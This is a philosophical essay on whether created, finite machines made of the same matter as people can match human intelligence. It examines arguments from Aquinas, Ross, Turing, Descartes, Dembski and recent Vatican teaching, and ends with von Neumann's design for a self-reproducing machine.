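# Can Created, Finite Machines Match Human Intelligence If They Are Made of the Same Matter?

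## The two arguments and the terms they use

Philosophers, theologians and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a machine could be as intelligent as a human. Much of the dispute is about particular abilities, such as conversation or mathematical proof, but two short arguments address the question more generally. The first is that no machine can match a person because machines are created, and created things are finite. The second, a reply to the first, is that people and machines are made of the same physical matter, so machines can also use whatever physical properties brains use.

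The argument from finitude runs as follows.

1. Every machine is a created thing.
2. Every created thing is finite.
3. Human intelligence is not finite in that way.
4. So no machine can equal human intelligence.

Hardly anyone defends all four lines together. The first is true by definition if "created" means made on purpose. The second comes from theology, and Thomas Aquinas gave it its classic defence in the thirteenth century. The third has support from some religious writers who believe people have an immaterial soul, and from some philosophers of mathematics who start from the logician Kurt Gödel's disjunction that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. An article on Mind Matters (2021), a site for news and commentary on natural and artificial intelligence, reached a conclusion similar to the fourth. It argued that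 people cannot build anything with spiritual capabilities, and tentatively inferred an "ontological barrier" (one set by the nature of the things involved) to a machine that surpasses its makers. That is weaker than line 4, since a machine could equal people without surpassing them.

The reply from shared matter is shorter.

1. Human intelligence arises from physical matter.
2. People can build machines out of that same matter.
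3. So machines can have whatever properties the matter gives to people, intelligence included.

The reply needs a further assumption, that builders could in principle put the matter into the right arrangement. A bucket with the right amounts of water, carbon and salts contains the matter of a brain but has no intelligence, so the arrangement counts as well. With that assumption added, the reply is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the first line. Even the philosopher John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that programs think, leaves room for it. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he required only that an artificial mind duplicate the brain's causal powers.

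But the conclusion concerns some possible machine, perhaps one assembled from living cells, while most people who ask the question have digital computers in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that present controversies centre on digital computers. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, complained that "Can a machine think?" had turned into a completely different question, whether a machine could think just by running a program. The two questions are easy to confuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, Sutskever told an audience at the University of Toronto that the brain is a biological computer and asked why a digital one could not do the same things. He called this the one-sentence summary of why AI will match human abilities. His argument also assumes, without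 saying so, that the material of a mind does not matter if its organisation is right, and that a digital computer can have the right organisation.

### Matter and organisation

People who hold that intelligence arises from matter are usually physicalists, who think that physical facts fix everything about a person, including the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this view with an image from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. Physicalists think minds depend on physical facts in the same way. More exactly, they hold that any possible world physically identical to ours is identical to it in every respect. If so, an atom-for-atom copy of a person, in the same surroundings, would have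 that person's intelligence.

Physicalism by itself implies nothing about a copy made of a different material. Suppose someone reproduces Lewis's picture in bathroom tiles. The tiled version is as symmetrical as the paper one, because symmetry depends only on the pattern, but it will not burn, because flammability depends on the material. Physicalism leaves open whether intelligence is more like symmetry or flammability.

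Substrate independence is the claim that quite different substrates can support the same mental capacities if their functional organisation is right. A substrate is the material that carries out a process, such as neurons or silicon. Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, described without mention of what the parts are made of.

Digital computation does seem not to depend on the material used to carry it out. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design he never completed, was to store numbers on wheels and cards. Given enough storage and time, it could have computed whatever an electronic computer can. Turing (1950) concluded from this, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that the use of electricity, which brains and modern computers share, has no theoretical importance. The philosopher John Haugeland later named the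 property medium independence. Formal systems, which are sets of symbols with rules for manipulating them, have it by definition. Whether brains also have it is disputed. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, objects that a successful computer model of a brain area does not settle the matter, because such models leave out most of what is in that area.

A related distinction is between duplication and simulation. Duplicating a thing means building another with the same physical powers, while simulating it means computing a description of how it behaves. A mechanical heart that moves blood duplicates the pumping of a natural one, but a computer model of a heart pumps nothing, even though it may predict every pressure correctly. For some activities, though, a simulation also performs the activity. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example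 of a program that composes in the style of Bach, which really does write music, whatever its quality. The same is true of doing sums and choosing chess moves. So if intelligence is only the ability to do intellectual work, a good enough simulation might have it, and the reply could extend to digital computers with little further argument. If intelligence also requires something that living tissue produces, as circulation requires a pump, simulation would not be enough.

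### Made, not grown

The argument from finitude uses "created" to mean made on purpose by an agent, rather than born or evolved. This distinction is hard to draw, as Turing found when he tried to define "machine". He wanted a definition that permitted every kind of engineering technique, included machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, and excluded "men born in the usual manner". Turing suggested requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, but a biologist might still rear a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would be inclined to call that constructing a thinking machine. He therefore stopped trying to permit every technique and admitted only digital computers.

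Without the exclusion, the answer would trivially be yes, because biology treats animals as machines of a sort, people are animals, and people think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore asks whether intelligence can be "made, not grown", which excludes all people, including those born after fertilisation in a laboratory.

Turing's exclusion is a reasonable convention for keeping the question interesting, but it is no evidence about what made things can do, and it creates problems for both arguments. The safest example for the reply from shared matter is a human body deliberately produced from human cells, which is very nearly the case Turing ruled out. The argument from finitude has a worse problem. In the theology behind its second premise, "created" covers everything except God, so people are created and finite too. If the word covers only artefacts, the theological grounds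 no longer single out machines, and a defender needs a separate reason to think that being built limits a thing in a way that being born does not.

### Four senses of "finite"

"Finite" means limited, but a thing can be limited in different respects. In the theological sense, a finite thing is limited in its nature. It is one kind of thing, with the powers of that kind. Aquinas held that only God is entirely free of such limits.

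Computer scientists more often use "finite" to mean that a thing has finitely many states. A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed, limited number of internal states and rules for moving between them. Turing's example is a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A short table giving the next position for each current position and lever setting describes the device completely. The number of states can be enormous. Turing put it at about 2<sup>165,000</sup> for the computer then working at Manchester, a number with about 50,000 digits.

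A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, also has only finitely many states, but its memory has no limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as reading and writing on an infinite tape. Real computers only approximate this, since none has infinite memory. However, Turing saw no theoretical difficulty in an unlimited store. Only a finite part would be in use at any one time, and engineers could add more as needed.

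Finite information is a separate limit. A machine that jumps between separate states has a storage capacity equal to the base-two logarithm of the number of states, which is about 1.6 bits for the wheel and 165,000 bits for the Manchester computer. Something that varies smoothly can have infinitely many states and still carry a finite amount of information. Chirimuuta gives the example of a forearm used as a signalling device. It can take up a continuum of angles, but the information it carries is limited by how well an observer can tell those angles apart. If the observer can distinguish 180 equally likely positions, each signal carries about seven and a half bits. Continuous variation in the brain therefore does not by itself give people an infinite store of information.

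Lastly there are finite resources, meaning limited time, energy and space. Everyone on a finite planet has these limits, brains and computers alike.

An argument about a six-digit odometer shows how someone can switch between these senses of "finite" without noticing. Suppose someone argues that an odometer is created and therefore finite, that a finite thing must eventually run out of numbers, and that a person who has learned to count never does, so no created thing can count as a person can. In the first step, "finite" means limited in nature. In the second, it means having finitely many states and no other memory, which is why the odometer rolls over after 999,999. A thing can be finite in the first sense without being finite in the second. A Turing machine that keeps adding one to the number on its tape has only a few states and a very limited nature, but it never runs out of numbers.

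The step about people changes the sense again, because it is true only if one ignores limits on resources. A person counting one number a second for eighty years, without sleep, would reach about 2.5 billion, while an odometer with ten wheels reaches nearly ten billion. A consistent comparison would either give both the person and the machine endless time and paper, or limit the person to a lifetime and the machine to its wheels.

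Turing found a similar mistake in the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour, which he said was "just a way of saying" that they lack storage. Until shortly before 1950, even a thousand digits of storage was very rare, and people had generalised from the machines they knew. To avoid shifting between senses of "finite", a defender of the argument from finitude has to choose one sense and show that every machine is finite in that sense and that human intelligence is not.

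### Three grades of possibility

Both arguments conclude something about what machines can or cannot do, and "can", like "finite", is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples of its different senses. No one can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would violate a law of nature. No one can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast.

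Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature. Here, "possible in principle" means both, whether or not anyone could do it in practice. Feasibility is a stricter standard. Chirimuuta counts something as feasible if the laws of nature allow it within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, leaving aside speculation about unrealistic new technologies. For example, the principles of computation allow a Babbage machine to run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. In extreme cases, physical possibility and feasibility merge. Chirimuuta treats a computation that needs a planet-sized computer and all the sun's energy for a billion years as physically impossible, not merely impractical.

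The argument from finitude has to show that a machine matching human intelligence is impossible in principle. Showing that one would be very hard to build is not enough, and a single possible machine, however impractical, would refute the argument. The reply from shared matter claims only that such a machine is possible in principle, not that anyone could engineer it. Writers on both sides of the wider debate often establish one kind of possibility or impossibility, and readers take them to have established another. For example, Rapaport argues that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI will not match human intelligence, and expressly leaves physical limitations out of the argument. If that is right, there may still be physical and practical obstacles. Chirimuuta argues that brain-like abilities probably cannot feasibly be had without brain-like material. That would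 count against getting them from silicon, but it doesn't support the argument from finitude, because it doesn't rule out a machine built from living tissue.

### Doing, understanding and being conscious

In this report, matching human intelligence means being able to do every intellectual task that people can do. This requires more than just being able to think, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a separate question from reaching the human level. It may also require less than having a mind. Suppose a machine translates a letter of condolence. It performs the task if the translation is good. It understands the letter if it grasps that somebody has died and that the writer is sorry, and it is conscious of the letter if reading it feels like something.

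The labels "weak AI" and "strong AI" mark part of this difference. Weak AI is the view that machines act, or will act, intelligently, and strong AI is the view that such action can also be real intelligence. Consciousness is a further question, since, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, behaviour indistinguishable from a human's would not entail a conscious person behind it. Philosophers disagree about how intelligent behaviour, real intelligence and consciousness are connected. Some think that understanding requires feelings. Others think that thought without feeling is possible, and the Internet Encyclopedia suggests that Christian orthodoxy may also allow this for God and the angels.

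An objection to one of the three may not apply to the others. The Mind Matters article concerned the capacity to worship God and to love other people. Even if no machine could have that capacity, it would take another argument to show that there is an intellectual task no machine could perform. Similarly, a critic who says that a machine does everything people do, but without understanding any of it, has granted that it matches human intelligence in performance.

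## The argument that created things are finite

Aquinas defended the premise in his theology textbook, the *Summa Theologiae*. In *Question 7. The infinity of God*, which New Advent publishes in English, he asks whether anything besides God can be infinite in its essence, or what it is. His answer depends on two terms from Aristotle. A thing's matter is what it consists of, and its form is what makes it the kind of thing it is.

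Aquinas thought that matter and form limit each other. *Infinity in Aquinas' Doctrine of God* (Tapp, 2016) illustrates this with clay that could become a brick or a statue. Once the clay is a brick, it can no longer become a statue in the same way, so the form has limited the matter. The matter also limits the form, because the form of a brick could belong to any number of bricks, but in this clay it belongs to one particular brick. Aquinas concluded that forms existing in matter are "absolutely finite, and in no way infinite". But he allowed that a material thing can be unlimited in some particular respect. Wood, for example, is one definite kind of thing but could take infinitely many shapes.

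This reasoning doesn't cover angels, which some theologians thought were forms without matter. To include angels, Aquinas used a more general argument that applies to every created thing.

1. A made thing has existence, but it is not identical with its own existence.
2. So it must receive its existence.
3. Whatever receives existence has it only as a particular kind of thing, within the limits of that kind.
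4. So no made thing is absolutely infinite.

Aquinas held that a created thing receives its existence and has it only as the kind of thing it is. A horse, for example, exists only as a horse. God is the exception because, for Aquinas, God is existence itself. Aquinas added that even God could not make an absolutely infinite creature, just as God could not make something that was both made and unmade, because either would be a contradiction.

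Someone who doubts that things receive their existence has no reason to accept the argument. But even if it is sound, it implies very little about ability. Its conclusion, that every creature is one kind of thing and not another, sets no limit on how many problems a creature can solve. Tapp explains that even infinitely many beings of infinitely many kinds, all infinitely extended, would have a lesser infinity than God's, since each would still be a being of some kind.

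In separate arguments about quantity, Aquinas denied that an actually infinite number of things could exist, but accepted a potentially infinite number, meaning one that can always grow. A computer whose owners keep adding memory would be potentially infinite, so these arguments don't rule it out.

### People are creatures too

Aquinas applied the premise to everything God created, including people. Tapp quotes a passage from Aquinas's commentary on John's Gospel, where he reasons that a created intellectual substance is finite, so it knows in a finite way and therefore can never fully comprehend God. If being finite in this sense ruled out human intelligence, no human would have it.

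This parity objection defeats the simple argument from finitude. A defender might reply that machines rank lower because mere creatures made them, but that relies on a different principle, that an effect cannot exceed its cause.

Aquinas had a better answer available in the same article. He considers the objection that the created intellect grasps universals, which are general natures such as triangle or human being. A universal covers endlessly many individual things, so the intellect seems to have infinite power, and a thing with infinite power should be infinite. Aquinas grants that the intellect extends "in a way" to infinitely many things, and he explains this by saying that it is not a form in matter. An angel's intellect is wholly separate from matter. A human intellect belongs to a soul with a body, but it is a power that "is not the act of any organ", so on this view understanding,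 unlike seeing, is not done by a bodily organ such as the brain.

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, explains why philosophers in this tradition think concepts cannot be physical. A circle on a blackboard has a particular size and position, but the concept of a circle applies to every circle. Nobody can picture 5,000,000 trees differently from 4,999,999, but everyone understands the difference between the numbers. If thinking about circles produced a circular pattern of activity in the brain, that pattern would be one more particular circle, and probably an imperfect one.

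The tradition claims that nothing physical has a definite general meaning on its own. A particular sign can still stand for something general. The printed word "circle" is one mark on one piece of paper, and it applies to all circles. But Feser points out that it does so only by convention and could have stood for anything. People can give a mark its meaning because they already have thoughts with meanings.

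If that is right, people differ from machines because they have an immaterial intellect, not because machines are created. According to Aquinas, angels have intellects even though they are created, and dogs have none even though nobody built them. The revised argument is that human understanding is not the work of any physical organ, that machines are purely physical, and that machines therefore cannot have that understanding.

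### Ross's argument from addition

The American philosopher James Ross tried to establish the crucial premise without theology. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he argued that some thinking is definite in a way that nothing physical can be. Feser uses a three-line summary by Peter Dillard, one of Ross's critics.

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
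3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking, such as adding, squaring or drawing logical inferences, is determinate if it follows one definite function and no function incompatible with it. A function here is a rule that fixes a result for every possible input, including inputs nobody will ever try. For example, someone who adds 11 and 11 would, barring mistakes, have got 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22.

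To show that physical processes are not determinate, Ross borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented a function called quaddition. Quadding two numbers gives their ordinary sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Adding gives | Quadding gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57. All its answers fit addition, but they fit quaddition equally well. If its owner entered 68 and 57, an answer of 125 would count against quaddition, but not against a similar function that starts to differ from addition at a thousand, or at a number too long for the display. One of Ross's examples differs from addition only after 10<sup>40</sup> years, beyond the conjectured life of the universe. However many answers the calculator gives, some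 function other than addition will also fit them all.

Kripke argued that a calculator's wiring doesn't settle whether its answer is correct, even if it settles what the calculator would display if someone entered 68 and 57. A calculator that shows 5 might be a working quadder or a broken adder, depending on the program it is supposed to be running. An engineer couldn't learn which program that is by opening the calculator and would have to ask the designer.

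Kripke raised the same doubt about people and drew the sceptical conclusion that there is no fact about which function anyone means by "plus". Ross accepted the point about machines but not about people. He argued that a process that fits addition and rival functions equally well is not really addition, so "the machine adds the way puppets walk". Since people really do add, he concluded that their adding cannot be wholly physical, though it may have a physical medium.

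Ross also argued from the number of states a brain can be in. If each thought were a brain state and the brain had, say, 10<sup>140</sup> states, infinitely many mathematical theorems would be beyond human understanding. Ross believed that none are, provided we ignore "accidents" such as a person's limited intelligence. But, as with the odometer, a fair comparison would ignore the machine's accidents too, and an idealised computer with unlimited memory has no limit on the length of the theorems it can handle.

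Neither argument depends on consciousness. Feser stresses that Ross, like Aquinas, was concerned with the ability to form concepts and reason from them, not with what experiences feel like.

The argument from addition is also compatible with a machine that matches people at every intellectual task. Ross accepted that machines get the results people get, perhaps more reliably. For him the results are only "the logical tail of the comet", distinct from the function itself. If he is right, a calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, but it could still get every sum right.

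*Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (Menuge, 2025) tries to identify differences that would show up in behaviour. One example concerns *modus ponens*, the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. A logic student who has followed the proof that this rule is sound will keep following it despite months of exposure to bad arguments, while a language model retrained on fallacies will abandon it. Another example concerns a book whose index has the entries "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". Readers soon see the joke and stop, but a program in a loop normally runs until something external stops it.

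These examples show little about what machines can do in principle, because both comparisons are uneven. Retraining changes a model's internal settings, so the human equivalent would be altering the student's brain, not giving the student bad books to read. A programmer can also add a monitor that halts a program when it repeats itself. Menuge counts an operating system that does this as an external intervention, but that depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine.

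### Objections and Feser's defence

One could resist Ross's argument by denying that human thinking is determinate and holding that people may only approximate addition, as calculators do. Feser attributes essentially this view to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Bernard Williams. Ross called its drawbacks "astronomical". If nobody ever really reasons in a valid form, no argument is valid, including any argument for this view. Denying that people add also requires a definite idea of what adding is, and having that idea is already determinate thinking.

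This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people never add. It is less effective against the solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, which holds that people count as meaning addition if they use "plus" as their linguistic community does. On that view, people do add in the ordinary sense, but not because of any inner state. Feser, following Searle, objects that the solution assumes "agreement" has a definite meaning, and asks how anyone knows that they don't mean "quagreement" instead. The objection suggests that communal agreement cannot fully explain meaning, but showing that the missing part is immaterial takes a further argument.

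Dillard attacked the other premise, that no physical process is determinate. An and-gate, a circuit whose output is "true" only when both inputs are, seems to differ definitely from an or-gate, which needs only one true input. Feser replied that we cannot tell from physics alone whether a circuit is a working and-gate or a faulty gate of another kind, because an artefact gets its function from its designer. Electronics partly supports him, since a circuit that produces a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an and-gate if high means "true", but an or-gate if high means "false". Still, what the circuit does with voltages is definite, and only the interpretation of those voltages is open.

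Dillard also suggested that Ross had confused a lack of evidence about which function a process follows with the lack of any fact about it. A detective may fail to identify a murderer even though there is one. Feser answers that Kripke's point was never about evidence, since Kripke held that even an omniscient God could not find the answer in a person's behaviour and sensations. But this reply assumes that the answer isn't already among the physical facts. A physicalist who thinks that meaning addition consists in some complicated physical arrangement will say that God would know what the person meant by knowing the arrangement.

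The physicalist must then explain what the arrangement is, and Ross and Feser are most persuasive on this point. The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that a thought's meaning might depend on the brain together with its surroundings. Feser replies that the brain and its surroundings form a larger machine, and that the same question applies to it. Saying that a brain state means "triangle" because triangles cause it does not obviously help either. Every triangle is also a trilateral, a figure with three sides, so the same things cause the state whether it means "triangle" or "trilateral".

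Robert Pasnau, a scholar of Aquinas, raised a different worry about arguments of this type. Thinking about something immaterial does not make the thought immaterial, just as thinking about a red sports car does not make the thought red. Pasnau was criticising Aquinas, but the point might seem to apply to Ross as well. Feser replies that Ross attributes determinacy to the thinking itself. A person who uses *modus ponens* is reasoning in a valid form, not just thinking about one.

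Evidence from neuroscience does little to settle the dispute. Brain damage can destroy the ability to reason, but Aquinas already knew that injury to a bodily organ can hinder understanding. His followers hold that the brain is normally necessary for thought, and deny only that it is sufficient. Feser compares a thought to a written sentence, whose meaning is not made of ink even though smudging the ink can make the sentence useless.

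Kripke objected that even if meaning addition by "plus" were a special kind of mental state, different from any behaviour, sensation or image, it would still be "a finite object, contained in our finite minds". He asked how any finite state could exclude a quus-like interpretation. Making the state immaterial doesn't obviously help, because an immaterial state of a finite mind is finite too.

Feser thinks this question wrongly separates a thought from its meaning. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it is also a cloud of particles, so one can describe it fully without mentioning fire. According to a long-standing view among Aquinas's followers, a concept has no nature except its meaning, so it can't be interpreted in another way. Feser argues that some signs must be like this, because otherwise every sign would need another to interpret it, without end.

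The regress is a good reason to think that interpretation stops somewhere, but the dispute is over whether it can stop at something physical. Physicalists can reasonably ask why a state that simply has its meaning is less mysterious in a soul than in a brain. Ross's argument therefore raises a serious unsolved problem for physicalists, but it doesn't prove that the problem has no physical solution. If it did, it would count against brains as much as computers, and the first line of the reply from shared matter would be false.

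### A soul for a machine

Turing considered a simpler religious argument in 1950. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted none of this, but tried to answer it in theological terms. He said the argument seriously restricts God's omnipotence. God should be free to give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a mutation that gave it a brain good enough to serve the soul, and should be equally free to give one to a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do. Both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

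Turing's reply works against the argument he described. The fact that God has not given machines souls doesn't show that no machine could have one. Bringsjord (2010) nevertheless defended the theological objection in *God, souls, and Turing*, arguing that it is stronger than Turing thought.

A follower of Aquinas could also answer that if God gave a computer a rational soul, the result might no longer be a machine but a new kind of living creature. In that tradition, the soul is the form of a living body rather than something added to a body that is already complete. This may be good theology, but it protects the conclusion that machines cannot think by reclassifying any machine that does. It gives no reason why such a creature could not begin as a machine built by engineers.

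However, Turing's reply doesn't support the argument from shared matter. His imagined machine thinks because God has given it a soul, and its matter only makes it suitable to receive one. Turing put little weight on the exchange, saying he was "not very impressed with theological arguments" and recalling that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus.

### The Vatican on artificial intelligence

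Recent Catholic teaching retains the immaterial soul but does not argue that machines are limited because they are created. In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It describes intelligence as a gift and as an essential part of how God created people in his own image. In this account, people have intelligence because God created them, which is nearly the reverse of the argument from finitude.

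The note distinguishes two senses of "intelligence". AI researchers use the word functionally, to mean the ability to produce appropriate responses by any means. In people, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, and includes an intuitive grasp of truth as well as step-by-step reasoning. The two offices accept that, in the functional sense, AI can often rival or surpass people's speed and skill in producing text and images, and can outdo them in areas such as data analysis and medical diagnosis. However, they maintain that it has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". They conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

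The offices give some reasons that concern the soul and others that concern the body. They attribute the intellect's capacity to transcend the material world to the soul. They also write that AI has no body and so cannot learn as people do from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. This second reason is an objection to software that works only with data. Without the point about the soul, it would have less force against a robot with senses, and less still against a machine made of living tissue. The offices also write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for change, but they state without qualification that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy.

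Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In a passage reproduced in Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo sees human dignity in the capacity to reflect critically, choose and love freely, and form authentic relationships. He writes that no computational system can create "a heart that gives itself, or a conscience that discerns good from evil".

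A heart that gives itself, like the capacity for love in the Mind Matters article, is separate from intellectual performance. Conscience is harder to separate, because telling right from wrong takes intellectual work. But in *Antiqua et Nova* conscience also involves hearing a call to do good and following it, and a machine might give sound moral advice without hearing or following any such call.

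## Whether a maker can make something as capable as itself

A second argument that machines are lesser because they are created relies on the principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause. It avoids the objection that people are created too, because it ranks created things by their makers. On this view, people have an infinite maker and machines have only a finite one.

1. An effect cannot contain more than its cause.
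2. God made people and is infinite, so line 1 sets no limit on people.
3. People make machines, and people are finite.
4. So a machine cannot contain more than people do.

The argument that machines must be less capable than people needs a further premise, that making always loses something. Without it, every other premise could be true and a machine could still equal people. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay from The Technium on creations that outshine their makers, explains why this premise feels right. Puppets can't breathe and paintings don't grow, so people imagine that some of a maker's genius is lost in the making. Yet plenty of children outdo their parents. A defender of the argument could answer that God is the real source of a child's talents. But in traditional theology God also keeps machines in existence, along with everything else, so the defender would have to explain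 why God counts as a cause of the child and not of the machine.

### Descartes's causal principle

René Descartes gave the best-known statement of the principle in the third of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He held that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. An efficient cause is whatever brings something about. Descartes recognized three degrees of reality. A property, such as a shape, has less reality than the object that has it, and a finite object has less than an infinite one. A cause can contain its effect by having the same feature, as a fire has the heat it gives to a kettle, or by having something higher that can produce the feature.

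Descartes used the principle in a proof that God exists. He found in himself the idea of an infinite being, and argued that an idea needs a cause with at least as much reality as the idea represents. He concluded that a finite mind doesn't have enough, so an infinite being must have put the idea there.

Descartes's degrees of reality don't measure ability. He counted both a stone and his own mind as finite substances, which gives them the same degree of reality despite the enormous difference in what they can do. The principle therefore gives no reason to think that a finite thing can't make a cleverer one.

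Some early critics, whose objections Descartes printed with the book, thought they had a counterexample to his principle. The sun, rain and earth are lifeless, but they seemed to produce flies and plants. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did, then the sun, rain and earth were not their total cause. The second half of this reply can answer any counterexample, because one can always say that there was more to the cause. But it also means that the principle doesn't rule out a machine more capable than its engineers. If such a machine existed, the principle would imply only that the engineers were not its total cause.

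Descartes doubted that machines could match people, but for a different reason. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he called reason a universal instrument, useful in every situation, and argued that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does.

### Dembski and the conservation of information

William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, has revived both ideas. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he asks whether a created thing can exceed its creator "in its very order of being" and not just at particular tasks. Blaise Pascal's calculating machine may have been better than Pascal at some arithmetic, but nobody would say it ranked above him. Dembski rejects the idea that artificial general intelligence, a machine that would match and then exceed all human cognitive ability, could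 surpass its creator in this way. It is one of three cases he can think of in which a creature is supposed to have done so, along with Satan's rebellion and Darwinian evolution.

A machine could rank below people in the order of being and still do every intellectual task they can, just as Pascal's calculator could do sums. Dembski's argument about ability rests on what he calls the law of conservation of information. According to Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), the law holds that a search redistributes information from existing sources and never creates it from nothing. Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025) reports that he introduces the law with the search for a hidden Easter egg. If the egg is in one of 1,024 places, someone searching at random will check about 512 of them on average, while someone with a helper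 can find it with ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining places. The second search is faster only because the helper already knew where the egg was.

Dembski thinks people are the helper for AI systems. He calls this the oracle problem, after the computer science term for an outside source that gives an algorithm answers. He argues that a neural network can only blend what is already in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, so it can't output anything fundamentally new. He also cites the paper *The Curse of Recursion*, which found that models trained on other models' text gradually lose the rarer parts of the original human material. He thinks people avoid the problem because they receive information from beyond themselves, as a radio receives a symphony. His example is the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had the key idea for a discovery while stepping onto an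 omnibus and thinking about other things.

The Easter egg example shows that guidance has to come from somewhere, but the source need not be the machine's maker, or even a mind. A metal detector can guide its owner to a coin its manufacturer never knew about. The argument from fixed dimensions is also weak, since English has only 26 letters and people keep writing new books in it. Models degrade when they are trained on their own output as if it were a fair sample of human writing. But they can improve by training on that output if something independent separates the good from the bad, as the rules of chess separate wins from losses. Poincaré had already spent fifteen days on his problem when the idea came to him. His testimony is good evidence that ideas can arrive without conscious effort, but it does little to show where they come from.

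Dembski's other argument, in *Artificial Intelligence’s Homunculus Problem*, develops Descartes's point about versatility. He imagines a library containing an algorithm for every well-defined problem. He argues that the library wouldn't be intelligent, because intelligence also involves choosing the right algorithm for the situation, which he calls a "search for a search". A chess program, for example, is no use if someone swaps the moves of the knight and the bishop. Dembski denied that this was a strict proof of impossibility, but he believed that nobody had made any headway on the problem. He cited the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the theorems also apply to brains, and people cope because they face only some of the possible problems. The claim about headway is also out of date. When Dembski wrote,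 he could still call machine translation a dud, but a single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems without anyone choosing an algorithm for each task.

### A misuse of Gödel's theorem

*Is artificial intelligence (AI) biblically possible?*, a page on the Christian question-and-answer site Got Questions, presents Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a powerful argument that a system can never become more capable than its originator. The theorem concerns statements that a consistent formal system can neither prove nor refute, and has nothing to do with makers and products. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because anyone can add such a statement to the system as a new axiom and get a stronger system. A program that reasons only from the old axioms could print the expanded list of axioms.

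Got Questions adds that to build something better than a human brain, people would first have to understand themselves fully and then surpass themselves, which it considers contradictory. This follows only if builders must fully understand what they build, but farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was.

### Von Neumann's machine that builds machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another more complicated than itself. He noticed that yes and no both seem obvious. Living things reproduce, and their descendants have become more elaborate through evolution, which suggests yes. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of that machine as well as the equipment to build it, which suggests no. By "complicated"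 von Neumann meant able to do difficult and involved things, though he thought even a crude count of parts would do for his argument.

He settled the matter by designing a machine on paper. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that he modified Turing's universal computer so that it operated on the same materials it was made of. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, including rigid girders, muscles, and devices for welding and cutting. It has three units and a tape carrying a coded description.

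- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, gets B to copy the description and A to build the machine, then attaches the spare copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

If the tape describes A, B and C themselves, the machine copies the tape, builds a second A, B and C, and attaches the copy. The offspring is a complete duplicate that can also reproduce. Von Neumann's design uses the tape twice, first as an object to copy and then as instructions to follow, so the tape never has to describe itself. This avoids the infinite regress that would arise if the tape had to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on.

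Adding any further device D, such as a calculator, to the description makes the offspring more complex than the parent.

| | Machine | What its tape describes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | A + B + C | A + B + C + D |
| Offspring | A + B + C + D | A + B + C + D |

The parent has no calculator, but its offspring has one and will pass it on.

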